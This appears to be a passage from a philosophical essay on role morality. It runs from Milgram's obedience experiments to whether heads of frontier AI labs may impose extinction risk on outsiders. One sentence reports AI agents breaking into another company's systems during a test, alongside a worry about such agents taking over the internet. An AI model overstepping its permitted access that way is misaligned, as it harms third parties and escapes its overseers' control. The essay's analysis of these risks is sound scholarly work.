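The test of reasonable acceptance must also specify whether a risk has to be justified to everyone beforehand or to the person who eventually dies. Suppose a water company can save each of its million customers $20 a year by using a cheaper filter that gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal infection each year. If we again value preventing a death at $13 million, the risk is equivalent to a $13 loss for each customer, so each gains $7 overall. Every customer therefore has some reason to accept the filter beforehand.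 But on average one customer will die each year so that the others can save $20 each, and it is much harder to justify the filter to that person.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk from people's point of view before or after anyone is harmed. Judging it beforehand makes small, shared risks easier to justify, while judging it afterwards seems to rule out much of ordinary life. For many outsiders, though, the choice makes little difference. If the $20 goes to shareholders in another city, customers who get nothing have no reason to accept the filter, even before anyone falls ill.

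With the extra premise, the rest of the argument carries over. The title of plant manager cannot cancel the villagers' claim against a grave danger, just as the title of strategist cannot cancel the dentist's claim against slander. The company can still try to show that the danger is small, shared or necessary, so there is more room for justification than with deceit. There is less room for making amends when the danger is that everyone exposed will die. A company that frightens a village for a year and then replaces the tanks can apologise and pay the villagers compensation, but it could not do so after a fire that killed them all.

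## Why people in roles feel less responsible

The campaign strategist who drove away half of a dentist's patients by spreading a false story may have felt that she was only doing her job. On Applbaum's view she had no permission to spread it, so her feeling needs another explanation. Psychologists have proposed several, most of which began as attempts to explain the experiments that Stanley Milgram of Yale University ran in 1961 and 1962.

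### Milgram's experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. They had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory, and each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. Each man met an experimenter in a grey coat and a second volunteer, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the accountant the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher".

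The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher had to test him on pairs of words and give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts.

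At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon after he fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Psychology students had predicted that about 1 per cent of people would reach 450 volts, but 26 of the 40 men (65 per cent) did. Many of those who did sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh.

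Milgram then varied the procedure more than 20 times. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compiled the results from his original records, including these:

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner shouts protests from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
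| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Someone else works the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Nearly everyone carried on in the version where someone else worked the switches. That version is probably the most like a job in a large organisation, where most people contribute to a harm without inflicting it themselves.

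The learner in Milgram's obedience experiments seemed to have volunteered, so he was not an outsider at the start. But in one version he agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 teachers still went to 450 volts after he had asked to be let out. By then, any consent he had given no longer covered the shocks.

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests. In Milgram's version, 79 per cent of those who went past that point continued to the end. In Burger's, 70 per cent were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in the 1960s, according to the magazine The Psychologist. If 79 per cent of those willing volunteers had then continued to the end, about 55 per cent of all Burger's volunteers would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79).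 Seeing another person refuse made little difference in Burger's study, although his volunteers saw only one person refuse and Milgram's saw two.

### The agentic state and displaced responsibility

Milgram thought that people usually act on their own purposes. But someone who enters a hierarchy and accepts another person's right to direct him may pass into what Milgram called the agentic state, in which he sees himself as an instrument for carrying out that person's wishes. He still cares about behaving well, but he judges himself by how well he serves the authority. Milgram thought this state was hard to leave. He noted that subjects in his experiments often said they would never have given the shocks if it had been up to them.

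Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, offers a less drastic explanation. He thinks people normally keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them, but that they can avoid this self-condemnation in several ways. One is displacement of responsibility, in which a person sees her act as the decision of whoever told her to do it. Another is diffusion of responsibility, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them feels responsible for it. People can also give the act a harmless name, or persuade themselves that it serves a good cause.

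The two explanations can sound alike, and Bandura cites Milgram's results in support of his own, but they differ. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company rejects a sick man's valid claim because her manager told her to. On Milgram's account, her moral concern has largely shifted from the sick man to pleasing her manager. On Bandura's account, her standards haven't changed and she would be troubled if she thought the decision was hers, so she tells herself it was the manager's. Bandura adds that good functionaries must still feel some responsibility, since someone who felt none would work only when told to. They feel a strong duty to their superiors but don't feel answerable for the harm.

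Milgram asked his subjects to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that obedient subjects assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves. This result doesn't fit either explanation well. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that subjects answered afterwards, when they had begun to reproach themselves, and may have felt less responsible while pressing the switches.

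### Engaged followers

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that the obedient teachers in Milgram's experiments knew what they were doing and thought it worthwhile, because they identified with the experimenter's research and believed in its value. On their view, which they call engaged followership, a teacher hears both the experimenter and the learner and sides with the one he identifies with more.

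Their best evidence is that direct orders usually failed. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, point out that only the last of the four prompts, "You have no other choice", was clearly an order, and that teachers who heard it nearly always refused to go on. The same happened in Burger's study. These people had already resisted three prompts, which may explain why they refused, but the order was also the least effective prompt in a later experiment that gave different prompts to different people. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that the order broke a promise, because the experimenter had told people that they could withdraw at any time.

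The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* describes an analysis that found many of Milgram's subjects were proud to have contributed to his research. They may have meant it, but people who have just done something disturbing also have a motive to find a good reason for it.

Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. Haslam, Reicher and Millard put 14 professional actors through Milgram's procedure. The actors stayed in character but weren't told what was coming. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to give stronger shocks, though the sample was small. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told people that an online task modelled on Milgram's would advance either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to persist longer for neuroscience, which looks more like typical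 science. People did so in the first two studies but not in the third. Grzyb and Dolinski cite research in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test.

Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment, with 80 people in Poland, was inconclusive. Half of the volunteers spent eight minutes teaching the learner his material before they tested him, which was meant to make them feel responsible for his mistakes. Of those who taught him, 77.5 per cent went to 150 volts, compared with 90 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who taught him did need more prompting. This fits the agentic state, but it could also be because teaching him made them identify with him more.

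Recordings of Milgram's sessions complicate every explanation. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the experiments. Most of the obedient subjects said they had carried on because they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed. Some may have said this to protect themselves. When Milgram sent his subjects a questionnaire about a year later, only about a fifth reported serious doubts that the shocks were real. In one version of the experiment, 58 per cent of those who had believed the shocks were real had gone to 450 volts.

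David Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since re-examined recordings of 136 sessions. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that they found the people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the rest of the procedure. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that these people broke the study's rules most of the time. Someone devoted to serving the experimenter or science would probably have taken more care, so perhaps many of them just wanted to get to the end. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) accepts that the experiments show that situations influence what people do, but argues that psychologists have read too much into them about human nature.

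### People who give the orders

A chief executive has no one giving her orders as Milgram's experimenter did, so the agentic state, which depends on commands from someone of higher status, does not explain her conduct well. When Milgram let 40 teachers choose the shocks themselves, only one went to 450 volts. This is weak evidence that an executive will do less harm than her staff, because those teachers had nothing to gain by going higher, whereas an executive usually has a goal that the harm would serve.

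Engaged followership fits her better, even though she leads the project, because it explains how someone who believes in a project can accept the harm it does. Bandura's account fits her for a similar reason. He considers moral justification, helped by euphemisms and flattering comparisons, the most powerful way to disengage conscience, because it lets people take pride in the harmful act as well as escape guilt for it.

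Leaders can also displace responsibility onto shareholders, competitors or the law, as when executives say their duty to make a profit left them no choice. Bandura describes how senior people avoid responsibility by staying uninformed. They do not ask obvious questions, and they let others know what they want without saying it. He quotes a US secretary of state telling a presidential adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, "Just tell me what I need to know."

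In 1977, J. Scott Armstrong, a professor of marketing, published a role-playing experiment based on Panalba, an antibiotic sold by the drug company Upjohn. Medical experts had concluded that Panalba was causing needless deaths, since safer drugs worked as well. Groups made up mostly of management students played the company's board and decided what to do. Their options ranged from withdrawing the drug at once to selling it for as long as possible while using legal and political means to fight a ban.

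Armstrong and his colleagues ran an exercise in ten countries in which groups played a company board deciding what to do about a drug that faced a ban. None of the 57 groups that played an ordinary board withdrew the drug, and 79 per cent chose to fight the ban. Yet when Armstrong asked other people to judge that decision, 97 per cent called it socially irresponsible. When the researchers told groups that a board should represent everyone the company affects, and described the effects on those people, about a fifth fought the ban.

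A description of the job was enough to lead these groups to go on selling the drug without being ordered to, and a different description led to different decisions. But the players knew that no patient would die because of what they chose. Some may also have been acting as they imagined directors do, although the real company had resisted the ban too.

### Professional identity and the sense of control

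In 2014 the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested whether people become less honest when they think about their profession. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, about half answered questions about their work at the bank, and the rest answered questions about everyday matters such as how much television they watched.

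The employees who had been thinking about everyday matters reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, close to chance. Those who had been thinking about the bank reported winning 58.2 per cent, or about two-thirds of a toss more per person. But when Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the study with several hundred bankers on three continents, they found no significant effect. Their 2019 results suggest that the original finding may not be true of bankers in general. Even if it is, the bankers in the original study were cheating for their own gain, which their role didn't require, so the study is better evidence about workplace habits than about obedience or devotion to a cause.

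Emilie Caspar and colleagues tested whether orders affect people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their results. People tend to judge the delay between a key press and the sound it causes as shorter when they press the key deliberately than when someone else moves their finger. In experiments published in 2016, pairs of women took turns pressing a key that cost the other money or gave her a painful shock, in return for a small payment. A tone followed each press. The women judged the delay to be longer when the experimenter had ordered them to cause the harm than when they had chosen to, and their brains responded less to the tone.

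In 2018 Caspar and two of these colleagues reported that people who gave orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they pressed the key themselves. So both the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out may feel less than fully in control of the harm. A 2020 study of soldiers and cadets found signs that working in a military hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people choose freely, but it did not find these signs in trained officers.

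These results suggest that "I was only following orders" can be an honest report of how an act felt. But the measure is indirect, and estimating a longer delay doesn't show that a person thought the act was permissible. Most of the evidence also comes from students, and *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) notes that obedience probably matters less to them than to soldiers, whose work depends on it.

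### What a feeling of permission proves

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. The psychology of roles suggests one:

1. People often feel that their role permits them to harm others.
2. Obedience, belief in a project and the habits of a workplace would tend to produce this feeling whether or not the role really gave permission.
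3. So the feeling is weak evidence of a permission.

Suppose 90 per cent of people whose role really permits a harmful act feel permitted to do it, and so do 80 per cent of people whose role doesn't permit it. If we start out thinking a role is as likely as not to permit the act, learning that someone feels permitted should raise our estimate only from 50 to about 53 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). These figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure because researchers would first have to agree on which roles permit harm.

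Explaining why people in roles feel less responsible doesn't show that they are wrong about what they are permitted to do. A jailer who locks up a burglar after a fair trial may feel untroubled only because he is used to obeying his superiors, but he is still right that he is permitted to do it. A jailer in a country with rigged trials may feel the same, so we have to look at whether the trials were fair to tell the two cases apart.

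It also does not weaken the arguments for a permission. Luban defends zealous criminal defence by appealing to the state's power over the accused, and we can assess that argument without knowing how defence lawyers feel or why. Gibson (2003), in *Contrasting Role Morality and Professional Morality*, accepts that role morality is a genuine and useful idea but warns that it may lead people to believe they can give up moral responsibility at work. This danger is a good reason to check a profession's arguments with people outside it, especially the people it harms, but not to reject those arguments without considering them.

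Psychological causes also influence how critics of a profession feel. More of Milgram's teachers refused when the learner was in the same room, although his supposed pain was no worse there. A defender of the obedient teachers could say that closeness clouds people's judgment, while a critic could say that distance does. The results don't show who is right. The better reason to think that the teachers in the next room should have stopped is that the learner had asked to be let out, and his request counted just as much when he was in a different room.

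### Whether the psychology excuses anyone

Evidence about why people act matters more for how much we should blame them. Since 26 of 40 ordinary men obeyed, it's hard to believe they were all unusually cruel, and few of us can be sure we would have refused. This is some reason to blame them less. But 14 men stopped under the same pressure, so refusing was possible. The learner's right to be released also didn't depend on how hard the teacher found it to disobey.

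A conscript who will be shot for refusing has a strong excuse, but Milgram's subjects risked little more than an awkward scene. Grzyb and Dolinski describe research suggesting that many of them feared exactly that. In versions where people could stop without confronting the experimenter, an average of about 11 per cent continued to the end, compared with about 55 per cent in versions where they couldn't. Fear of embarrassment explains much of their obedience, but it is a poor excuse for apparently endangering a man's life. Subjects who sincerely and reasonably believed that nobody was being hurt have a much better excuse.

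Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes an engineer whose superiors ordered him to sign fraudulent safety tests for the brakes of a fighter plane. He signed, lamenting that he had two sons to put through school. If he would have lost his job by refusing, we may reasonably blame him less than the people who gave the order. But the pilots were in the same danger however much we blame him, and they had no reason to accept it so that he could put his sons through school.

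Leaders usually have less excuse than the people who work for them, because they face less direct pressure, have more power to change what happens, and often decide how responsible everyone else will feel. A chief executive could make it safe for staff to object, and could have her managers meet the people a decision endangers. If she instead splits the decision among six departments and asks not to see the details, she may sincerely feel that the harm wasn't her doing. But she helped cause both that feeling and her ignorance, so neither does much to excuse her.

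## What is said in defence of the heads of frontier AI labs

The heads of frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can't say they didn't know their work might be dangerous. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more capable models, and Altman and Amodei have explained at length why they think this is right.

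Two dangers come up most often. One is that people could use AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. The other is that a company could build a superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any human, that pursues goals nobody intended and that nobody can stop. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that nobody was hurt, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet.

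### How great insiders think the danger is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in Revkin's (2026) *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger thought the current risks were low.

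Axios also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. He and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

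These figures are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and they could be far too high or too low. Even so, a lab head who believes there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster has to justify continuing despite it, whereas DuPont's managers could at least say they had thought the chemical in their neighbours' water was harmless.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that building AI is not like rolling dice, because its builders' choices change the odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is a fair point about his own lab, but he doesn't control his rivals' choices.

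The danger falls on about eight billion people, including children and people who have never used a chatbot. Nearly all of them are outsiders, since few work for a lab or own shares in one and, as Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Altman has asked few or none of them for permission. Even paying customers have agreed only to terms of service.

### The reasons they give

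Amodei's first reason is the good AI could do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and notes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which Altman wrote with his co-founder Greg Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It mentions scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks, and adds that competition among companies helps prevent a concentration of power.

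A second reason is that others will build AI if these companies don't. Amodei writes that holding back may place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

Amodei's third reason is influence. He says Anthropic set out to start a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are commercially possible and its competitors copy them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

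None of these reasons depends on being a chief executive. An engineer, an investor or a government minister could give any of them.

Reasons that depend on the office play a much smaller part. Chief executives have duties to their companies, but Altman doesn't claim that these duties permit him to endanger people. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that OpenAI "will not put the world in harm's way", and that it shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. He also accepts the interviewer's description of OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work humans do) benefits all of humanity. But OpenAI chose that mission itself. A promise to pursue it may bind OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't cancel the claims of people who never accepted it.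 And if building AI threatened humanity, the mission would be a reason to stop.

A lab head might also appeal to her responsibility as a leader. If the risks depend as heavily on the builders' choices as Amodei believes, she has a grave duty to choose well. But this is a duty to take care if she builds AI, and doesn't show that she may build it.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The claim that someone else will build AI can mean that stopping would make no difference. It can also mean that continuing makes things better, because others would build it worse.

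The first claim is true only if, when one lab stopped, another would build an equally dangerous system about as soon as the first would have, and the decision to stop would not change anyone else's behaviour.

There is some evidence for the first two. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But a few months could matter. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

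The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody. But the villagers go just as hungry as before. The example shows what is wrong with saying that one's share of a harm is too small to count.

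One defence is that if the head of a lab stopped, someone else would do the same work. A bandit who refuses to join a raid doesn't help the villagers if another bandit takes his place. Glover took this excuse seriously, but he warned that people who use it tend to overlook side effects. For instance, a scientist who refuses to work on a weapon may encourage others to refuse. Coxon was a little-known researcher, and Axios reports that his resignation post drew over 110 million views. A chief executive who stopped and explained why would probably have a much greater effect.

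Even if stopping would change nothing, that wouldn't show that going on is permissible. A hired killer may know that his client has another killer ready, but his victim still has a complaint against him. Someone who judges acts only by their results may disagree, but for her, the claim that stopping would change nothing also removes much of the reason for going on. If rivals would build the same systems just as soon, they would also find the same cures, so a lab head can't credit those cures to her own work.

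The excuse also depends on other people using it. If three labs each continue because the other two would, they can produce a race that none of them wants. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. He accepts that this reasoning helps explain what the companies do, but says an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman told the Council that being in a race is no reason to make rash decisions.

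### "Someone else will do it worse"

Bernard Williams discussed the second claim in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought utilitarians would have to say that George should obviously accept. He objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what other people do as for what he does himself, and requires him to give up his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful.

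This objection applies better to a worried safety researcher who joins a lab reluctantly than to Altman or Amodei, who believe in the work. George's case also differs from theirs because he could reduce the danger by working slowly, while a lab that hopes to influence its rivals has to keep up with them.

Williams's other example is more favourable to the labs. Jim comes to a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious. If nobody knows which captive Jim will shoot, each captive's chance of dying falls from certainty to one in twenty. So each has a reason to accept the offer, which is what Applbaum's test requires. If a careful lab lowered everybody's risk, its head could give all of us a similar reason to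 accept the lab's work.

She would have to show four things:

1. The rivals would build AI more dangerously than she would.
2. Her lab would sometimes get there instead of them, or would make them more careful.
3. These gains would outweigh any danger she added, including by speeding up the race.
4. She had no safer way to achieve as much.

### One more careful competitor

Suppose two labs are racing to build superintelligence, and whichever wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A third, more careful lab is deciding whether to join. If it joins, all three are equally likely to win, so the overall risk is the average of the three labs' risks. These figures are invented.

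| What the careful lab does | Risk if a rival wins | Risk if the careful lab wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| Joins, and the pace stays the same | 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Joins, and rivals copy some of its safeguards | 17% | 10% | 14.7% |
| Joins, and everyone hurries | 26% | 14% | 22% |

In the second row, the careful lab lowers the overall risk only because it sometimes wins in a rival's place. The third row adds Amodei's race to the top. In the last row, the careful lab's arrival as a third competitor leaves everyone less time for safety work, and the overall risk rises to 22 per cent ((26 + 26 + 14) / 3). The careful lab is still much safer than its rivals, and safer than they were before it joined, but it has made the world more dangerous. If its own risk is 14 per cent, this happens whenever its arrival raises each rival's risk above 23 per cent.

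So to establish that she is reducing the danger, a lab head has to show how her lab affects the others, as well as that it is the most careful. The evidence on this effect is mixed. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that good practices do spread, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could spread good practices from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully. Benton (2026), who recently left Anthropic, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety.

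The history of the labs is another reason for doubt. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar hopes but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic, and later of xAI, distrusted OpenAI. At most one of these companies can be the safest, but each new one added a competitor.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, offered a way to check such reasoning in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He says someone is racing when she does something that would otherwise be bad because she thinks it is better for the world that she wins than that someone else does. He doesn't rule this out, but he thinks people in a race are likely to misjudge it, so they should follow rules that limit the damage if they are wrong. He proposes eight:

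1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. Have a plan for leaving the race.
4. Keep checking how close the race really is.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for your opponent to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
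8. Notice when you can't live up to your own principles.

Saunders has the atomic bomb in mind. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get it first, but most of his colleagues carried on, even though their good reason for joining no longer applied.

To meet the second principle, Saunders thinks it isn't enough for the benefits to be slightly greater than the costs, since the estimates may be wrong. He suggests that benefits of perhaps ten times the costs might be enough, and he also wants independent people to review the case. In the example above, a fall from 20 to 16.7 per cent would be a large gain if it were certain, but a small error about the pace of the race could turn it into a loss.

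Saunders thought OpenAI was failing to meet his standards. While the company was drafting its safety framework, a senior executive asked whether it might ever want to release a system in the most dangerous category. OpenAI then committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers. Saunders also saw no serious attempt to follow the principles on racing.

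### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, published an open letter urging people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have information and resources the public lacks. He also accepts that shareholders, profit and the race constrain chief executives. But he rejects the arguments that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build superintelligence safely.

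An employee could answer, as George's colleague does, that someone less careful would take her place, and this may well be true of her job. Bengio replies that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a safety researcher may make each model somewhat safer while helping her company release the next one sooner.

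Bengio runs a non-profit lab that would like to hire some of these people, so he isn't a neutral adviser. But people who leave a lab can still influence it. Benton, for example, left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are.

### The labs' best replies

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world. That is surely right, but they could still be less careful, or use the AI to dominate other countries. Saunders shares this fear, though he is more afraid that both sides will cut corners on safety.

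Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as he could without losing. So even this critic accepts a form of the replacement argument, though he disagrees with Amodei about whether anyone has yet tried hard enough to make racing unnecessary.

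The labs can reply that they are trying to reduce the risks. Altman and Amodei both asked the Security Council for international safeguards, but the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new system of global governance. A lab can't make a treaty with China by itself. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman says OpenAI has slowed down before and will do so again.

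These steps are some evidence that the two men mean what they say, and make it more likely that their labs are safer than some rivals would be. They don't show that the race as a whole is safer with these labs in it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But a lab could believe that safe AI is possible and still make the world more dangerous by hurrying everyone else, so it would also need to be willing to stop in that case.

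### What a successful argument would justify

Suppose the facts are as favourable as in the second row of the table, and one careful lab lowers everyone's risk from 20 to 16.7 per cent. The head of that lab would have a strong justification for going on if she had no safer way to do as much good. But the justification wouldn't come from her role, because an investor or engineer whose work had the same effect on the risk would have it too.

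The head of a reckless lab may have the same title, the same duties to her investors and an equally inspiring mission, but she wouldn't have this justification. The careful lab's head would also lose it if her lab began to speed up the race, even though her job hadn't changed. The replacement argument can justify a particular person's actions by their effects, but it doesn't show that the role itself creates a permission.

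## Whether leading a frontier AI lab carries a special permission

A jailer's role permits him to lock up a burglar, which a neighbour may not do. But whatever justifies the head of a careful AI lab in endangering people could also justify one of her engineers. A lab head who says that her role permits her to endanger people has to show that her position is like the jailer's.

### Whether it is a role in the needed sense

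Running a lab is a role in the broad sense, since it is a publicly recognised position with duties. But lawyers, soldiers and judges hold positions that other people define and police, and this is much less true of lab heads.

| Role | Who writes its rules | Who may enter | Who can discipline the holder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Courts and bar associations | People who pass the bar's tests | Courts and bar authorities, which can end her right to practise | Representing clients under the law |
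| Soldier | Legislatures, treaties and commanders | People the armed forces enlist or conscript | Commanders and military courts | Defending the state |
| Judge | Constitutions and legislatures | People whom officials appoint or voters elect | Higher courts, which can reverse her, and bodies that can remove her | Deciding cases under the law |
| Head of a frontier AI lab | Legislatures for companies in general, and the lab itself for most of the rest | Anyone who founds a lab or whom a board appoints | The board, which can dismiss her | The mission the company has chosen |

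In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary normally answers to the people she serves. Shareholders, for example, can sue an executive or vote out the board, but humanity can do neither. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, outsiders can't sue directors who fail to do this, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

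In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. So a board may find it hard to discipline a lab head whom staff and investors support. A dismissed lab head can also raise money and found another lab, while a lawyer who loses her licence can't simply move to another firm.

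The labs' safety frameworks are their closest equivalent to professional rules. Häggström describes OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, under which the company would test its models for dangerous abilities in four areas, including hacking and weapons development. Each model's rating, from low to critical, determined what OpenAI could do with it. These are real constraints, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them. Its 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas a lawyer must keep clients' secrets even if other firms stop doing so.

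The job of leading a frontier AI lab may become better defined, as medicine and law did. A clearer definition still wouldn't create a permission to harm outsiders, since Sanson's job was as well defined as any and he executed people who had no fair trial. A lab head would also need one of the grounds that justify some harmful acts in other roles.

### Consent and the taxi driver

Consent can justify the danger only if the people exposed to it know about it, agree to it and have a real way to refuse. Researchers who join a lab may meet these conditions, but they can consent only for themselves.

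Häggström compares Altman, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You would tell him to wait, because jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

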